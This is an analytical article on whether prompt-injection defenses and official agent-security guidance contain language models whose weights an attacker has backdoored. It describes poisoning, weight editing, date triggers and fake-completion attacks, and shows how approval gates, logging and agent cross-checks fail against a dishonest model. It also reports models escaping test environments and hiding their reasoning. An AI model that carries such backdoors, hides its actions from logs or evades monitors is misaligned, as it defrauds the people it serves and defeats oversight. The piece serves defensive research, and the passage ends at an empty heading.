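# Do Prompt-Injection Defenses Also Contain a Model Whose Weights an Attacker Controls?

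## Prompt injection, backdoored models and the controls in question

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around an AI language model. The attacker places instructions in text that the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them against its user's interests. A backdoored model can do the same damage because someone has made the model itself behave well until a certain condition occurs and then act for the attacker.

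Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 papers that propose defenses against prompt injection in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, and noted that most work in the field assumes a model's training data can be trusted. Governments have begun to advise on AI agents, which are models that can act through other software. In May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and five partner bodies issued joint guidance on adopting them. Yet many organizations run models that strangers trained, and a defense that protects an uncompromised model from malicious text may or may not contain a model that an attacker controls.

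### Models, agents and tool calls

The text a large language model produces depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. On its own, a model can only write. An agent is a model connected to software, called a harness, that lets it act, for example by sending email or running commands. According to Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the harness prepares the text that the model reads, manages memory, supplies passwords and other credentials, applies approval rules, executes the model's requests and feeds the results back. How much harm a bad model does therefore depends heavily on the harness. The same hidden fault may produce only odd text in a chat window, but cause real destruction where the harness gives the model access to a company's files and cloud accounts.

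Wang and colleagues describe how such a system runs. The agent starts with a system prompt from its developer and a request from its user. The model then writes a tool call, a piece of structured text that names an operation and its arguments. The harness runs the operation, and the result joins the model's context, the running text from which the model produces its next step. Even a well-formed tool call is only a request, and a harness can refuse it, as Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*.

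For example, an AI accounts assistant at a medium-sized company might compare incoming invoices with the company's supplier records and pay what is due. It may make at most 20 payments a day of up to $5,000 each, and only to payees on the finance department's approved list. To pay a bill, the model writes a tool call with a payee, an amount and an invoice number, and the company's payment software carries out or rejects the call.

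### Instructions in an invoice and instructions in the weights

In a direct prompt injection, a hostile user types the malicious instruction. The indirect kind, where the instruction arrives inside data, is the greater threat to the accounts assistant. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties to it: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working on it, and an outside source that the agent consults and the attacker partly controls. Suppose a line on a supplier's invoice says to send the money to another payee on the approved list. If the model treats the line as an order, the company pays the wrong firm. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how injection defenses work in combination, lists a changed transfer recipient as one of the standard outcomes.

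According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they receive data and instructions through the same channel. Databases had a similar flaw for decades, which attackers exploited by typing commands into search forms. Developers put separators between the parts of a model's context, but Wang and colleagues explain that the model still processes the whole context as one sequence, so untrusted text can imitate trusted text.

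A backdoor needs no such confusion. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, define it through the agent's policy π, the rule that takes what the agent observes, o, to what it does. If t is the trigger, then

π(o) = π_malicious(o) when o contains t, and π(o) = π_normal(o) otherwise.

The attacker wants the malicious behavior to trigger reliably and the model to otherwise work well enough that nobody gets suspicious. A backdoored accounts assistant might pay every bill correctly for months, then, from a chosen date, add one extra payment to each day's batch and leave it out of the daily summary.

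In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built something close to this that stole credentials instead of money. They fine-tuned (trained further) two small open models so that, once the system date reached a chosen year, the agent issued the correct tool call and a second one that sent the user's credentials away. Six poisoned versions did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and on no more than 0.6% of the others. None of their replies in that test mentioned the theft. This silence came from the training, because the original model mentioned the upload in over 90% of its responses when shown the same call and its result.

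Triggers come in many forms. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, distinguish a trigger in the user's instruction from one in the agent's surroundings, such as a particular file in a directory. Matsuoka adds combinations of ordinary words, conditions that build up over several turns, and the presence of a particular tool or set of permissions. Testing a model in a chat window before connecting it to a payment system can miss that last kind. NIST, writing about older predictive models, describes backdoors as the only attacks that need control of both the training data and the later input. With a date trigger, the attacker doesn't need to control the later input and can publish the model and wait for the date.

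In all these cases, the attacker fixes the trigger and the behavior in advance. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* contrasts them with a model trained to pursue a general goal, such as advancing one person's interests, which chooses actions to suit each situation. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judged that models still lacked the situational awareness and agency to do this but might soon have them. Such a model is harder to defend against because it could try another approach when a control blocks the first.

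Matsuoka distinguishes weight backdoors from malicious rules in an agent's stored memory, malicious plug-ins and ordinary malware in a software package. Any of these could leave the same unexplained payment in the log, but they need different remedies. For example, replacing the model would remove a backdoor but not malicious rules in memory, which have to be wiped separately.

### How attackers come to control the weights

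The least direct route is through training data. Developers gather much of it from the public web, and NIST notes that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains that a dataset lists and replace their content. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by researchers at the AI company Anthropic in which just 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights). They also report a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories used to train DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model. Users could then get past the model's guardrails.

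A prompt injection against one agent can become a lasting backdoor in another. Developers often record a strong agent working on live websites and train a cheaper agent on the recordings. In an attack that Boisvert and colleagues call environment poisoning, a web page injects the strong agent, the recording of its misbehavior enters the training set, and the cheaper agent learns to repeat the act whenever similar trigger text appears. Across their three kinds of attack, including this one, a small number of poisoned demonstrations was enough to produce agents that leaked confidential user information with over 80% success.

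The attack is easier for a malicious publisher or fine-tuner, who runs the training. Li and colleagues observe that users pick ready-made specialized agents because good ones are expensive to develop, and Pallakonda and colleagues add that users choose largely by benchmark scores. The publisher in *SilentCall* fully controls the training but has no control over the victim's prompts, deployment or monitoring. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, reports that backdoors in pretrained models can survive further training by the victim. A company that fine-tunes a backdoored model on its own clean invoices may therefore keep the backdoor.

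Someone can also alter a finished model. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), a study of the risks of fully transparent models, describes an adversary who edits published weights and redistributes them. Tanveer installed a triggered response in a model of 2.78 billion parameters by changing about 0.0002% of them (some 5,600 numbers) in under six minutes. On eight reference prompts, the edited model and the original agreed on the most likely next fragment of text at every position Tanveer evaluated. The triggered response was only a short marker text. Separate runs produced text formatted as tool calls, but Tanveer did not establish that any harness would execute them, so the work does not show that a hidden edit can be used to move money.

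File checks offer limited protection against a backdoored model. A checksum, the digital fingerprint of a file, confirms only that a download matches the published version, so it will also match if the attacker published both the file and the checksum. Safe file formats and malware scanners guard against code that runs when the model loads, not against what the model does afterwards, as *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) explains. Pallakonda and colleagues did detect their backdoor by probing the published weights, so that paper goes too far in claiming that nothing can tell a backdoor from any other capability until the trigger appears. An attacker can also plant instructions in a downloadable model without changing its weights. A model file in the GGUF format also contains a chat template, a small program that formats each conversation before the model reads it, and *Inference-Time Backdoors via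 Chat Templates* (2026) notes that anyone with standard file-editing tools can change it.

Insiders are the last group of attackers. Banerjee and Aarne list them among the main threat actors, alongside nation-states, terrorist organizations and misaligned AI agents. An insider at the company that develops the model may have access to the training data or the stored checkpoints. Matsuoka remarks that the original developer has unusually broad power, since it controls training, evaluation and the record of where the model came from. An administrator at the company that runs the accounts assistant can attack by swapping one model file for another, which takes no skill in machine learning. The administrator probably also knows the payment limits and who reads the logs.

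### Knowing the weights and controlling them

Someone who steals a model's weights does not necessarily control the model. NIST classifies an attacker's knowledge as black-box (little or none), gray-box (partial), or white-box (full knowledge of the system). It Separately records whether the attacker can change the training data, the documents the model reads in use, or the model's own parameters. Banerjee and Aarne make the same distinction in information-security terms, calling theft a breach of confidentiality and tampering a breach of integrity.

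A thief who copies the accounts assistant's weights can run a private copy and try out wordings for a fake invoice until one works. The thief can also compute gradients, which indicate how each change to the text would shift the model's output, and use them to automate the search. *Can Open Be Too Open?* reports that such white-box attacks can beat the best black-box ones and that some carry over to other models. Nine of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed assume white-box access. *CounterSteer* (2026) tests an injection defense that adjusts a model's internal activity. It gives the simulated attacker the defense's exact settings to measure how much of the protection depends on secrecy.

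All of this helps the thief write better injections, but the company's own assistant is unchanged, and the thief must still get it to read the invoice. The assistant's defenses therefore face a stronger version of the threat they were designed for. This changes only if an altered copy goes into service. NIST's category of "model control" blurs this distinction a little, because it includes anyone who can modify openly available weights, even though a modified copy on the attacker's own computer harms no victim until a victim runs it.

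An attacker can also control a model without knowing its weights. In the scheme that Boisvert and colleagues tested, the attacker poisons a web page and shapes the model that the victim deploys, without ever seeing the weights, the gradients or the training set. The attacker knows only the public interface, meaning what agents of this type observe and which actions their environment accepts.

### The two attackers side by side

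| | Prompt injection | Attacker-controlled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Where the malicious instruction sits | In an invoice, email, web page or tool result | In the model's learned numbers |
| When it is present | While the text is in the context, or longer if the agent saves it to memory | In every session, dormant until the trigger appears |
| Does clean input remove it? | Yes, if no trace remains in memory | No; at best it keeps the trigger away |
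| Do all copies fail together? | Only the copies that read the text | Possibly every copy of the same file, and at the same moment if they share a trigger such as a date |
| What the attacker can know about the controls | Whatever probing, published documentation or a leak reveals | A publisher knows common designs but seldom the victim's own; an insider may know everything; a trigger can depend on the tools and permissions that the model sees in use |

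The row on clean input needs a qualification. Removing the trigger would keep a backdoor inactive, but Pallakonda and colleagues point out that nobody can remove a trigger without knowing what it is. Rewording the input at random does not solve this, because the task may depend on the trigger. Li and colleagues note that replacing words that express what the user wants changes the request. For the accounts assistant, the trigger could be today's date or a supplier's name, and the assistant needs both to pay bills.

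Matsuoka observes that the usual assumption of independent failures doesn't hold when copies of a model share a flaw. An injected invoice causes one company to make one or a few bad payments, whereas a backdoor in a popular model could start skimming money from every customer on the same morning. Injection can also spread widely, for example through a popular web page, but then the text is public and defenders can find it and take it down.

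### Four groups of controls

Surveys sort defenses against prompt injection by where they act. Of the 41 papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 18 work on the model's input or output text, seven on its internals and 16 on the agent's actions. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) divides defenses into prompting, filtering, training and system design. When the model itself may be hostile, it makes more sense to group controls by what they depend on, which gives four groups.

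Some controls train the model to resist injected instructions. SecAlign fine-tunes a model to give lower priority to commands that appear in data, and an instruction hierarchy trains it to rank the operator's and user's instructions above anything it finds in a document. An accounts assistant with such training should read an invoice for information without following any instructions in it. Detectors that read the model's internal activity belong in this group too, because the weights produce that activity.

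A larger group of defenses marks or filters the input. Spotlighting transforms untrusted text so that the model can recognize it, while others delete suspicious passages or block the whole document. Of the 13 runtime defenses that Chen and colleagues assembled, nine modify or screen the model's input and two more clean tool outputs.

Other defenses use information-flow control, which labels each piece of data by its source and permitted readers, then allows or blocks actions based on those labels. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) gives Fides and CaMeL as examples. Fides attaches the labels inside the planner, the part of an agent that decides which tool calls to make. CaMeL derives the permitted data flow from the user's trusted request. A rule of this type would keep account details from an invoice out of the payee field of a payment.

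The remaining controls limit or check the agent's actions from outside. They include the assistant's payee list and payment caps, as well as sandboxes, human approval, monitors that inspect each tool call, and least privilege, which means giving a component only the access its task requires. Products already use some of these controls. Chen and colleagues mention the sandbox and tool permissions in the coding agent Codex and the approval gates in Claude Code.

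Whether a control is outside the model depends on what enforces it. If the company writes "at most 20 payments a day" into the assistant's system prompt, the rule holds only as long as the model obeys it, whereas the payment software can enforce the same rule regardless of what the model does. According to Matsuoka, cutting an agent's permissions reliably reduces what it can do only under complete and independent mediation, and a permission list that the model itself interprets does not provide this. The same problem arises with checkers. The defense that Li and colleagues propose asks the suspect agent to compare its own plan with the user's instruction, so the check runs on the same weights that are under suspicion. Using a second copy of the model as the auditor would be no better, at least when the trigger is present.

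## What government guidance assumes about the model

Official guidance on AI agents usually lists poisoned or backdoored models among the threats but offers little advice specific to them. The attack-specific defenses that agencies recommend are usually for prompt injection. Many of their general recommendations, such as narrow permissions, would also restrain a backdoored model. Others fail if an attacker controls the model, and the agencies seldom point out the difference.

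### Which threats the official texts name

In January 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, asked the public for advice on securing AI agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) divides the risks from an agent's model into three categories. The first is attacks through data, either in training (poisoning) or in use (indirect prompt injection). The second is models with intentionally placed backdoors. The third is uncompromised models that cause harm anyway, for example by pursuing the wrong objective. Four days later, NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* moved poisoned models into the second category and renamed it insecure models.

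CAISI therefore treats backdoors as a separate risk, but none of the 24 lettered questions in its request mentions them. Prompt injection comes up in the questions once, as the example of an attack that a control inside the model might resist. Someone worried about backdoors could still raise them in response to the questions on supply-chain security or on the documentation that model developers should give their customers. The request also mentions agent designs "with trusted models" as a new kind of mitigation, but doesn't explain how an organization would come to trust a model.

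The gap is wider in *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, guidance that six agencies released on May 1. Australia's cyber security center (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber security centers of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies describe data poisoning, supply-chain tampering and model manipulation as ways to attack agents. They also warn that a compromised agent can act as an insider threat, using its legitimate access to steal data or disable defenses while appearing to work normally. A backdoored accounts assistant would fit that description.

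Their recommendations are less specific. The main text lists more than 100, covering design, development, deployment and operation. Only one mentions prompt injection, and it recommends filters. None mentions a backdoored or poisoned model. A further 14 recommendations, on future risks, mention neither threat. These counts understate how much of the advice applies. The agencies recommend checking that outside components come from trusted sources and testing procedures for recovering from a compromised agent, both of which matter if the model is backdoored or poisoned. They also recommend an instruction hierarchy, which is a defense against prompt injection, though the recommendation doesn't use that term.

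NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning treats the two threats more equally, and its 2025 edition defines both. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition, which adds an index of attacks on agents and is open for comment until December 18. The draft, Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), sorts attacks partly by the stage of a model's life at which they occur, so it lists attacks on training alongside attacks on a model in use. It is mainly a reference work, which NIST intends to provide a common vocabulary for later standards and practice guides.

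*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST, NSA and CISA published in October, mentions backdoored models only to set them aside ("super intelligence" is now the US government's preferred term for AI). It followed a summer in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. The three agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent breaks its operator's rules or safeguards through significant actions that neither the operator nor any adversary instructed. A footnote classes the actions of a backdoored model, like those of an injected one, as instructed, so neither counts as the primary cause of a control incident.

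Yet these practices suit a backdoored model better than most advice about injection does. The agencies tell developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their controls. They recommend giving an agent only the access it needs, restricting its network connections to an approved list where possible, and routing the permitted traffic through a monitored gateway. These measures don't depend on the model behaving as intended. Johnson also notes that the agencies warn against relying solely on other AI systems to monitor an agent. The president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had told Congress that leading developers did almost exactly that in their test environments.

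The definition of a control incident is harder to apply. A company that finds an unexplained payment will not know at first whether the model had a backdoor, read a malicious invoice or made a mistake, so it cannot know whether it had a control incident until it finds the cause.

The latest US advisories, from November 30 and December 1, instead warn about attackers who use AI agents to carry out intrusions faster and against more targets (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*).

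### The confused deputy

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The article compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which ensure that the database never treats a user's input as a command. No equivalent exists for language models, which have no built-in distinction between commands and data. David C concludes that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection and suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

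A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow. The tool can't approve payments, but the agent can, so the attacker uses the tool to send carefully crafted requests that get the agent to approve payments. In the logs, the approvals look like a trusted agent's normal work, which delays discovery.

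Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it check whose authority is behind each request. David C argues that nobody can do this reliably for a language model. The article recommends that organizations instead reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and avoid language models where they cannot accept the remaining risk. It aligns its advice with a baseline security standard for AI models and systems from the European standards body ETSI, which the six agencies also list as a resource.

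The article's central advice is to assume that an attacker could directly use every tool the model can call, and to constrain the system's actions with ordinary software rather than rely on keeping malicious text out. The article doesn't mention backdoored models, but the advice would apply to them too, because the payment software enforces its limits either way.

Another of David C's recommendations does depend on an honest model. It comes from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, who proposed that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Let P(x) be the set of actions that a company would allow x to take, and let s₁ to sₙ be the outside parties whose text the model has read. The rule then amounts to

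allowed actions = P(user) ∩ P(s₁) ∩ … ∩ P(sₙ).

Suppliers may not order payments from the company's account, so a model that has just read a supplier's invoice may not order them either. The company would need separate components to read invoices and make payments. But when the accounts assistant has read only the company's own records, no outside party's limits apply, and it keeps all of the user's privileges. A backdoor that activates on a certain date can then use those privileges.

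The rule would cover backdoors only if the company counted whoever trained the model as a party to everything the model does, and so included P(trainer) in every calculation. A company that would not let an anonymous publisher order payments then could not let that publisher's model order them, regardless of what the model had read. That conclusion is reasonable, but it would leave few permitted uses for many downloaded models.

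The confused deputy metaphor does not fit a model whose weights an attacker controls. A confused deputy is loyal but mistaken about who is giving the orders, so clearer information helps. It does not help when the deputy is knowingly working for the attacker. Marking an invoice as untrusted data does nothing against a backdoored assistant, because the instruction to steal never came from the invoice.

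David C expects an attacker to need several attempts to get an injection right, so failed tool calls can give early warning. Someone who trains a backdoor can make those attempts on a private copy of the model, and the victim may see nothing in the logs until the first successful theft. An attacker who guesses wrongly about the victim's tools might still cause some failed calls.

The six agencies' other description, the insider threat, fits better. Employers have long protected themselves against dishonest staff by limiting what one person can do alone and keeping records that the person cannot alter. This comparison is also imperfect, because a popular model, unlike a dishonest employee, can be in use at thousands of companies at once.

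### What the recommended controls assume

Most of the controls in this table come from ASD's ACSC and its partners. David C supplies the rule about lowering privileges.

| Control | Recommended form | Does it presume an honest model? |
|---|---|---|
| Input filters | Detect malicious instructions in what the agent receives | Yes. An instruction in the weights never passes through the filter |
| Instruction hierarchy and "do-not-do" rules | Tell the model which instructions come first and what it must not do | Yes. The model has to obey |
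| Privileges lowered according to the data's source | Give the model no more power than the party whose text it is reading | Yes. Privileges stay high while all the text is trusted |
| Least privilege | Give the agent the minimum access for its task | No, if software outside the model enforces it |
| Human approval | Require a person's consent to high-impact actions | Partly. The person must see the real action, and the model must not choose when to ask |
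| Agreement among agents | Have several agents approve a moderately risky action | Yes, for at least some of the agents |
| Component registries | Admit only listed components from trusted sources | They presume an honest and secure publisher |
| Logging | Record tool calls, decisions and the agent's reasoning | No for tool calls that the harness records; yes for the agent's own explanations |

Filters have problems even with a model no attacker has tampered with. David C warns that attackers can rephrase a malicious instruction in endless ways, so blocking known bad phrases is a poor defense. If the model has a backdoor, a filter could help only if it happened to remove the trigger.

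Of the six agencies' recommendations, least privilege carries over best to a model whose weights an attacker controls, and several others strengthen it. The agencies advise against letting agents change their own privileges and recommend that a central service check authorization for every request. Checking only at startup is risky because an attacker can exploit an outdated permission. In the accounts assistant example, the payment software would check the current payee list for each request, and nothing the model wrote could change that list.

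The agencies specify that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. If a backdoored model made that decision, it could ask about harmless actions and carry out the theft without asking. Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) make a similar point in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They say an agent that takes 50 actions and presents three for approval creates only an illusion of oversight. If the accounts assistant describes an extra payment as an overdue bill in an approval request, the reviewer needs to see the payee and the amount from the tool call itself, along with the original invoice. Even then, people who approve hundreds of requests may stop reading them.

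More seriously, the six agencies' advice on having agents check each other doesn't require the agents to run on different models. The agencies recommend that several agents approve moderately risky actions, and that a human also approve the riskiest ones. They suggest redundant agents that validate each other's outputs, and a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. If these agents all ran on copies of one backdoored model, they could all approve the same theft.

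A registry of approved components would stop what the agencies call squatting, in which someone publishes a malicious agent under a name resembling a legitimate agent's. It would not stop a backdoor introduced into a reputable publisher's model through poisoned training data. The agencies also want agents to prove cryptographically that they are running the expected, unmodified code. Hayum and colleagues propose a similar measure for open models, in which cloud providers would sign statements that a particular model ran on their machines. Both measures would detect an administrator swapping one model file for another but, like a checksum, would miss a backdoor in the file the company meant to run.

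In an appendix, the six agencies advise including only components that the owner fully understands. Taken literally, this advice would rule out every large language model. Hayum and colleagues explain that a model's behavior emerges from billions of parameters, and that neither defenders nor attackers can see exactly where its decision boundaries are.

Some of the advice on logging does allow for a dishonest agent. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it. They also recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare the agent's reports with the system's own logs. That comparison could catch the accounts assistant leaving a payment out of its daily summary. Recording the model's reasoning is less dependable. Hayum and colleagues point out that such monitoring depends on the reasoning being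 honest, and cite OpenAI research in which penalizing a model for bad thoughts taught it to hide them. An attacker who supplies a backdoored model may have trained it to hide its reasoning too.

Gradual rollout is a less obvious case. The agencies advise giving an agent little access at first and expanding it as evaluations go well. They also suggest lowering an agent's trust score when it behaves strangely and keeping a known-good version to return to. These measures work against faults that appear early. A model with a backdoor set to activate on a certain date could pass every stage and gain access at each one before then, and the earlier version might contain the same backdoor. The agencies knew of the general problem, since they warn elsewhere that agents may behave differently under evaluation.

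Their broadest recommendation, that organizations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, avoids these difficulties. It probably rules out an assistant that pays suppliers.

### What respondents told CAISI about backdoors

CAISI received over 80 substantive comments in March. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) summarized them in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, published by the think tank Technology Policy Institute, and found a consensus that indirect prompt injection was the greatest threat. None of their ten main findings mentions backdoored models. The closest is a call to treat the origin and integrity of data as a security problem.

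Some respondents did raise backdoors. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a US policy institute, put them first among the vulnerabilities it discussed. FDD's *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) explains that a trigger could sit in the public submissions or contractor documents that federal agencies process. Its examples are less convincing because neither involves a model's weights. One is BRICKSTORM, a conventional backdoor in enterprise software, and the other is a set of 824 malicious add-ons among about 10,700 in a marketplace for agent skills. FDD also calls prompt injection potentially the more important concern, and it does not include backdoored models in the list of attacks it wants federal security testers to cover.

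The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry-supported nonprofit, named attacks on a model's integrity as one of four main concerns. It explained that poisoned data can plant dormant behavior that ordinary inputs later trigger, and cited recent research on detecting backdoored open models. But it then asked for research and guidance in five areas, mentioning prompt injection in two and backdoors in none.

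*Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the response from the AI search company Perplexity, counts language model providers among the possible adversaries but devotes its discussion of defenses to indirect prompt injection. Anthropic (2026) lists prompt injection, poisoned memory and compromised tools as the threats worth tracking, and leaves out backdoored models.

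Wallsten and Oh Lam report no respondent who said that existing controls already deal with backdoors. The most common position, shared by Amazon and Microsoft, was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks to agents instead of building a new one. FDD agreed, but identified gaps in those frameworks, including a lack of supply-chain controls for model weights and training data. It asked the government to require vendors to provide an AI bill of materials showing a model's lineage and the origin of its data. This could help buyers avoid suspicious publishers, but a publisher who planted a backdoor would be unlikely to disclose it.

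Anthropic made the best case for relying on familiar controls. In its response, the company argues that security depends on the whole system, and that asking how much damage a compromised model could do is more useful than asking whether someone can compromise it. It recommends sandboxes, narrow credentials and separation between sessions, so that even a compromised agent cannot do anything catastrophic. It notes, for example, that an agent that makes payments does not necessarily need to be able to pay arbitrary recipients. Anthropic was writing mainly about injection, but its argument does not depend on how the model was compromised.

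Li, Zhang and colleagues likewise call for a layer of conventional code that blocks prohibited actions whatever the model produces, with lists of permitted tools and rate limits on financial transactions. They consider such mechanisms the most mature of the defenses they review.

Anthropic's suggestions for the model itself do not apply in the same way when an attacker controls the weights. Anthropic recommends training agents to ask when they are unsure, to present a plan before acting and to flag actions that are hard to undo. On the most complex tasks, its model Claude asks for clarification on 16.4% of turns. A backdoored model could do all of this in its ordinary work and still take the attacker's intended action without flagging it.

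The Frontier Model Forum was less confident in traditional security. It accepted that conventional controls can govern an agent's environment and tools, but said the model and the harness both pose risks those controls were not designed for. The two positions are compatible if containment has a limited aim. A payee list can stop a backdoored accounts assistant from paying a stranger, but it cannot show that a normal-sized payment to an approved supplier is theft.

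Anthropic described a related gap in NIST's guidance on security incidents, which is not designed to flag a system that has valid credentials and stays within its permissions but pursues the wrong goal. Anthropic was writing about uncompromised agents and asked NIST to develop terms for such failures. The October definition of a control incident provides one, but it excludes backdoored models. A company whose model had a backdoor would therefore have to use the older guidance, which has this gap.

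Banerjee and Aarne identify a larger gap in their separate report on tampering. The research organization RAND has published a framework for protecting model weights from theft, but they found no comparable framework for tampering, with defined security levels and concrete advice. They want NIST to write voluntary guidance to fill this gap. AI control, one of the four approaches they describe, focuses on detecting and blocking harmful behavior in use, because nobody may ever be certain of a model's integrity. But their proposals cover only the most advanced models, so a company that downloads a small specialized model from a stranger would still have no guidance written for its situation.

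## Experiments on defenses inside the model and the prompt

The agencies' advice to filter an agent's input and train it to rank instructions assumes that no attacker has tampered with the model. Researchers have also tested such defenses on compromised models. The best of them stop nearly all ordinary injections but few of those that use a backdoor. Simpler defenses, which only add text to the prompt, do little against malicious instructions in a chat template. The defender did better in a few cases, most clearly when the attacker had poisoned only a tiny share of the training data.

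### How the defenses work

Delimiters mark where an invoice begins and ends, so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. The prompt can also include a reminder not to follow any instructions in the text that comes next, or a warning that the text may contain an attack. The "sandwich" defense repeats the user's request after the invoice, so that the last instruction the model reads is a legitimate one. These defenses are easy to add and can be used with any model, but they can't force the model to comply.

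Attackers can also imitate delimiters. In a fake-completion attack, the invoice contains an invented answer to the user's request, followed by what looks like a new request. The model moves on to the new request as though it had finished the old one. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) found that this attack succeeded 96% of the time against two undefended models when it copied the real delimiters.

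Their defense, also called StruQ, starts with software that marks the parts of the prompt with reserved symbols and deletes any copies of those symbols from the untrusted data. The researchers then fine-tune the model on a mixture of normal examples and examples whose data contains an extra instruction. On both kinds of example, training maximizes the probability of the answer to the legitimate instruction. After this training, handwritten attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time. An automated attack that used the model's gradients to search for effective wording still succeeded in 58% of trials on one model and 56% on the other.

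Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, traced this weakness to the training objective. A language model can give so many different responses that making a good one more likely hardly affects the chance of a particular bad one. SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of responses to the same attacked input x. The good response, y_w, answers the user, and the bad one, y_l, obeys the injection. The training minimizes

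−log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability before this training began. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls as the good response gains probability relative to the bad one.

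The strongest automated attacks on two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, succeeded 89% and 97% of the time with no defense, 27% and 45% with StruQ, and 1% and 8% with SecAlign. SecAlign did not make the models less useful in general. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy applies a similar idea but also ranks the system prompt above the user's messages. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes attacks, designed around a model's architecture, that break fine-tuning defenses of this kind even in honest models.

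StruQ and SecAlign both assume that whoever supplied the model is trustworthy. Of the three parties in StruQ's threat model (the model provider, the application developer and the source of the data), only the data source is untrusted. SecAlign's attacker may know the weights completely, as someone who had stolen the model would, but can only write text for the model to read and cannot poison the model itself.

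### A backdoor that makes injections work

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, assumed that an attacker could reach the model before the defender by adding examples to a developer's fine-tuning data. The attacker might do this by publishing a useful dataset or working as a paid labeler, for instance, but had no control over the training itself. The poisoned examples taught the model to obey any instruction that appeared with a trigger and ignore the original request. The instructions in those examples were harmless, so screening for dangerous content would have found nothing.

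An attacker targeting the accounts assistant would first poison a dataset that the model's developer used, then send an invoice containing the trigger and an instruction. This attack still requires malicious text to reach the model, unlike a backdoor triggered by a date.

The team fine-tuned three open models on 100,000 examples, 2% of them poisoned, and then applied StruQ or SecAlign using about 20,000 more examples. In the main test, each model had to answer 500 questions about documents, each containing an instruction to output a phishing address. The table gives the success rate of the best of five ordinary injection methods, then that of the backdoored injection.

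| Defense | Qwen2-7B (ordinary / backdoored) | Mistral-7B (ordinary / backdoored) | Llama3-8B (ordinary / backdoored) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 100% | 71.2% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Repeated request (sandwich) | 99.8% / 100% | 16.4% / 100% | 99.6% / 100% |
| Warning | 100% / 100% | 88.4% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Reminder | 100% / 100% | 93.0% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| StruQ | 25.2% / 100% | 7.0% / 96.4% | 39.4% / 100% |
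| SecAlign | 0.4% / 97.8% | 0.4% / 97.8% | 0% / 98.2% |

With SecAlign, every ordinary injection method had a success rate of 0.4% or less, but the backdoored injection succeeded in about 98% of trials on all three models. A buyer who ran a standard injection test would have rated these models nearly perfect. Defenses that only add text to the prompt had no effect on the backdoor, and some made ordinary injections succeed more often. On Llama3-8B, adding a reminder raised the success rate of the simplest injection from 25.8% to 71%.

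The comparison makes SecAlign look slightly better than it is, because all five ordinary attacks were handwritten. SecAlign's developers measured success rates of up to 8% with automated attacks on similar models, though even at that rate the gap is still very large.

The backdoor also worked for instructions unrelated to phishing. When the injected instruction was one of 160 simple questions, the attack succeeded in at least 90% of trials under either StruQ or SecAlign. It was less successful at extracting a password that the system prompt told the model to keep secret, working in 59% to 63% of trials under SecAlign. On Mistral-7B, most ordinary injections extracted the password in 51% to 56% of trials, so the backdoor added little there.

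### Where the defender did better

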